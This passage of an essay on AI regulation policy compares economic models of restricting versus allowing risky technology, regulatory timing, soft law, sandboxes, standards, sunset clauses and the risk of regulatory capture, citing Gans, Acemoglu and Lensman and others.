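Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It may also be harmful, in which case it causes damage of 30 in every period in which people use it, for a net loss of 20. The government puts the probability of harm at p. It can allow the technology at once and learn from its use, or restrict it for one period, test it and then decide. The example simplifies a model from the economist Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), and gives both periods equal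 weight. The expected values are:

- allow now, with the option to withdraw it later: (10 − 30p) + 10(1 − p) = 20 − 40p
- allow now, with no way back: 2 × (10 − 30p) = 20 − 60p
- restrict, with tests that reveal the truth: 10(1 − p)
- restrict, with tests that reveal nothing: 10 − 30p, or 0 if that is negative and the restriction stays

| Choice in the first period | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 40% | p = 60% |
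|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, reversible | 16 | 10 | 4 | −4 |
| Allow, irreversible | 14 | 5 | −4 | −16 |
| Restrict, reliable tests | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Restrict, useless tests | 7 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

At a risk of 10%, the government should allow the technology whatever the other assumptions are. At 25%, the answer depends on them. If the government can withdraw the technology later, allowing it is better (10 against 7.5). If it can't, the better choice depends on the tests. Restricting first is better if the tests work (7.5 against 5), allowing is better if they are useless (5 against 2.5), and the two are equal if the tests catch half of all harmful technologies.

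The size of the damage matters just as much. When nobody can withdraw the technology, tests are reliable and the damage is 30, restricting first is better once the risk exceeds 20%. That threshold falls to about 5% if the damage is 100, and to 0.5% if it is 1,000.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes earlier work in environmental economics that weighs the sunk costs of a regulation against the lasting damage it prevents. In the example, a restriction the government can never lift is worth nothing, so at 25% even an irreversible technology is the better choice. The Delaney Clause, still partly in force after 68 years, shows that this worry is realistic.

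Gans's main point is that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people behave. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. In such cases regulators need to see the technology in real use, so a pause may teach them little. Frontier AI has both kinds of risk. A developer can test before release whether a model can break into a network, but laboratory tests can't show what a billion users will do with it.

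A government could also let the technology go ahead and make its developers pay for any harm. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found that such liability beats advance restrictions in many scenarios, because companies then take possible harm into account when they choose what to develop. But the model caps the damage at twice the value of a single innovation step, so it offers little evidence about catastrophes, which a company could not pay for anyway.

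### Slower adoption and speed limits

The best-known model in this field recommends going slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. An industry should adopt the new technology when

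gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its arrival rate if it is, and η is the probability that the industry cannot switch back. The last term is the present value of being stuck with the harmful technology. Caution is justified in this model only because some industries may be unable to switch back. If all of them could, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive.

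In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries could not switch back. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it also makes a disaster worse.

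These durations are very sensitive to the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. At that rate, a loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of 71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is 500. At a discount rate of 5%, the figures would be 42 and 83, much closer together. The link between faster progress and slower adoption also reverses when the damage is small compared with the technology's output.

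The model is about how fast companies should adopt a technology, but it also bears on when legislatures should act. Companies that suffer only part of the damage adopt too early, and a late law cannot undo irreversible adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the new technology from the most dangerous industries until it has a safe record would be better than no regulation. The EU has partly followed this approach of restricting the most dangerous uses first. Its outright bans on certain AI practices applied first, but its duties for other high-risk uses come last.

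Acemoglu and Lensman assume that regulators learn at the same rate however few companies use the technology, an assumption Gans rejects. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They study a regulator who knows less than the company and cannot be sure of its motives. In their model, an "adaptive speed limit" does as well as any policy in the worst case. It caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. The company can still go slower if it privately learns bad news. Of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep to later.

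For AI, the hard part would be deciding what to cap. A limit on training computation is easy to state, but developers keep training more capable models with the same amount of computation.

A pause also has to come at the right moment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when developers should stop to do safety research. In the model, an early pause protects more of what follows. A later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the danger during the wait can outweigh the gain.

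### A simulation based on the AI Act

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to measure whether it helps more to start legislation earlier or to roll it out faster. Kim drew one S-shaped curve for the spread of AI and another for the coverage of the rules, and called the area between them the "social burden". The rules reach 10% coverage after a lag of L years and take another D years to reach 90%, so they are halfway there at

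midpoint = L + D/2

Kim set L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force, and D at two years, the Act's original general phase-in period. Starting a year earlier cut the burden by 64.2%, compared with 30.3% for shortening the rollout by a year.

That ranking follows largely from the formula. Taking a year off L moves the midpoint by a year, twice as far as taking a year off D, as Kim notes before running the simulation. If L falls by only half a year, both strategies move the midpoint equally, and the same equations give a cut of about 33% for the earlier start and 30% for the faster rollout.

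Other assumptions are also doubtful. One is that AI was halfway through its spread one year after ChatGPT and 94% of the way after three, which would leave almost no further spread after November 2025. Another is that the burden depends only on when rules arrive, so a bad early rule counts as much as a good one. Starting a year earlier would have put the AI Act into force in August 2023, before negotiators had agreed on any duties for general-purpose models.

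Kim warns that the percentages illustrate a structural trend and are not predictions, but advises governments to start early with soft law. That may be good advice, but an early start would score better in these equations whatever the rules required.

### Soft law

Soft law is faster to draft because it needs no legislative vote, and officials can issue it while they are still unsure what a statute should require. Experts wrote the EU's code of practice for AI models in a little over nine months. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA show that soft law can work very well when the body that issues it controls funding.

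Without such a hold over companies, soft law can delay binding rules. The European Commission relied on voluntary principles for children's safety on social networks from 2009 and didn't propose the Digital Services Act until almost 12 years later. Germany gave up on voluntary promises much sooner, partly because it had paid for a test of whether companies were keeping them. A government that starts with soft law should arrange such a test at the outset.

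Soft law is less accountable because experts and companies often write it together, and voters have little say over it. Companies also lose some certainty, since following a code may not protect them in court. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, regard soft law as a useful trial run for binding law but not a substitute for it. They want compulsory minimum standards that officials revise as they learn.

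### Delegated acts and adjustable thresholds

Legislators can set a law's aim and let officials change the details, as the EU does with delegated acts. This speeds up the drafting of revisions but not of the first version. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's computing threshold, but the Commission has kept it at its December 2023 level. Reuel and Undheim were therefore wrong to say that the Act has no provision for updating the threshold, but their criticism has proved fair in practice.

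The American rule on children's privacy had the same problem. The Federal Trade Commission could revise it without Congress, but still took more than 12 years to adopt each revision. Officials who can update a rule may have other priorities, or may not know how to change it. Reuel and Undheim suggest writing into the law the conditions that would trigger a review. For the EU's threshold, the condition could be a certain number of models exceeding it.

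The European Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it, so elected politicians have less influence over the details. Companies also have to plan for a threshold that may change while a model is still in training.

### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause only requires someone to re-examine the law. Most of the delay in updating rules has occurred between a rule going out of date and someone proposing to change it, and both clauses are meant to shorten that period.

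Scheduled reviews and expiry dates have a discouraging record. The EPA is supposed to review its air quality standards every five years but rarely finishes without a lawsuit. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in early 2006. Reuel and Undheim propose that standing committees of officials and outside experts lead the reviews, on a published timetable so that companies know when to expect changes. That might make reviews more punctual, but a legislature could still ignore the results.

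Sunset clauses are particularly risky for safety rules because opponents can end a rule just by preventing a vote to renew it. A safety law up for renewal could fail the way the Kids Online Safety Act did. That bill had near-unanimous support in the Senate but got no vote in the House.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This can shorten recognition time, because officials see problems before the product is widely used, and the regulatory delay for products that turn out to be safe. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends such small experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

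The two-period example gives this idea some support. If the risk is 35% and nobody can withdraw the technology, allowing it everywhere loses 1 on average, while restricting it and learning nothing yields 0. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of possible use that the government allows. Allowing just under half of possible use then gains about 1. The trial is worth a small expected loss because it may prevent a much bigger one.

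Real sandboxes are far smaller than that, so they would miss harms that appear only when a large part of society uses a product. A small trial also doesn't limit the damage if the product gets out of it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. There is little evidence that sandboxes lead to earlier rules. They are also somewhat unfair, because companies that get in receive advice and exemptions that their competitors do not.

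### Technical standards

Legislators can draft a law faster by leaving the technical details to standards. The time saved may be lost later, as it was when the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because standards were missing.

International standards are no quicker. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, complained that the standard on AI risk management from the international bodies ISO and IEC took four to five years, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). His figure probably includes preparatory work, because ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 6 February 2023, about three years and eight months after formally approving the project. Even that period, about 44 months, is longer than the 38 months the EU took to get the AI Act from proposal to signing.

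The European standards bodies have tried to speed up. They normally put a draft out for comment and a first vote, revise it, and then hold a formal vote. In October 2025 they decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards if the first vote was favourable, leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

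Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of one such standard to 12 July 2026. That was about nine months after the public comment stage was due to begin, but more than three years after the Commission asked for the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is adopted, the Commission must still review it and publish a reference to it before companies that follow it can presume they comply with the law.

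Speed and legitimacy conflicted throughout. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and who could take part. According to the European Ombudsman, investigators asked the Commission in January 2025 about the bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on the AI committee. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) also criticises the costs. Standards bodies usually charge for their documents, so a small company may have to pay to read the details of what the law requires of it.

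### Working with weak knowledge

None of these techniques helps a government decide what to do when it can neither wait nor predict. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, addressed this problem in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He thinks the Collingridge dilemma is real but less serious than it sounds, because knowledge and control vary from case to case, and a government can make up for having little of one with more of the other.

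A new technology often does harm in a familiar way, so regulators can act without understanding everything about it. Engineers may never have seen a particular engine before, for example, but they know what its exhaust gases do. In civil aviation and nuclear power, severe accidents are too rare and complex to predict reliably, but control is strong because a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection. Parson counts recombinant DNA research as another case where control made up for weak knowledge, though he concedes that people may just have been lucky.

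The difficult cases involve a newly discovered kind of harm, effects that depend heavily on how people respond, or a technology too loosely defined to target. Parson puts AI in the last group, which fits AI in general better than frontier AI. A rule for "AI" has to cover both exam marking and medical devices, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so regulating those models is more like regulating nuclear power stations. The comparison fails once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because control then passes to everyone who has a copy.

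Where waiting is too dangerous, Parson recommends acting on weak evidence. Officials would take speculative risks seriously, for instance by asking how people might want to use a new capability. They would impose controls early, sometimes on research itself, and tighten or loosen them as they learned more. Technically competent bodies would get more power to decide what the rules cover. Parson admits that this would move power from elected politicians to experts and would raise the question of how companies could appeal.

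Parson's successful cases also show when a lag is tolerable. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which worked because most of the damage built up slowly and did not suddenly become permanent. Waiting to regulate a model that helps people release dangerous viruses could fail the first time someone uses it that way.

### Do adaptive rules invite capture?

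Regulatory capture means that an industry's influence bends rules away from the public interest. Rules that officials can easily change seem especially exposed to it, because each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, and companies have the resources to attend every meeting while most citizens do not. AI regulators also depend on developers for much of their information. Reuel and Undheim accept that capture is a danger of their approach, along with shallow analysis and uncertainty for business, and propose outside review boards as a check.

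The AI Act gives some reason for concern. France and Germany pressed for a higher computing threshold to spare their own companies, and the first big amendment mostly postponed or lightened duties. The amendment does not prove capture, because the missing standards were a real problem, but it does show that there is pressure to weaken the rules.

Companies can also capture fixed rules and early ones. In 2017 five American states passed laws on delivery robots after lobbying by Starship, a start-up whose robots weighed about 40 pounds. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) reports that a Wisconsin legislator apparently set the weight limit at 80 pounds by doubling that figure. A competitor's robots weighed slightly more than 80 pounds, so they exceeded the limit in Wisconsin, Florida and Idaho. Legislators had acted before most people had seen such a robot, so their main source of advice was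 the company with a product to sell.

Waiting can make regulatory capture more likely. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race in which officials learn about a technology while its industry gains money, employees and political allies. By the time officials know which rules are needed, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Gans treats a technology as either reversible or irreversible, whereas in Callander's account it becomes harder to reverse as its industry grows. This strengthens the case for acting early, even when the technology itself could still be withdrawn.

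Callander's argument also exposes a gap in the other economic models, by Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo, which all assume a regulator who wants what is best for society. A captured agency could raise a speed limit at will, so the limit would offer little protection. One answer is to let officials tighten a rule quickly but require a legislative vote to loosen it. That would protect against lobbying, but it would bring back the rigidity of the Delaney Clause whenever a danger turned out smaller than people had feared.

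Callander prefers to give the job early to an independent agency with clear authority, ideally a new one. *Radical Optionality* likewise argues for building up governments' capacity to regulate advanced AI now, whether or not one expects the technology to go well. Building capacity first partly avoids the choice between acting early and acting late, because a government can hire experts and secure access to information before it knows which rules it will need. An agency that can test models itself is also harder to mislead.
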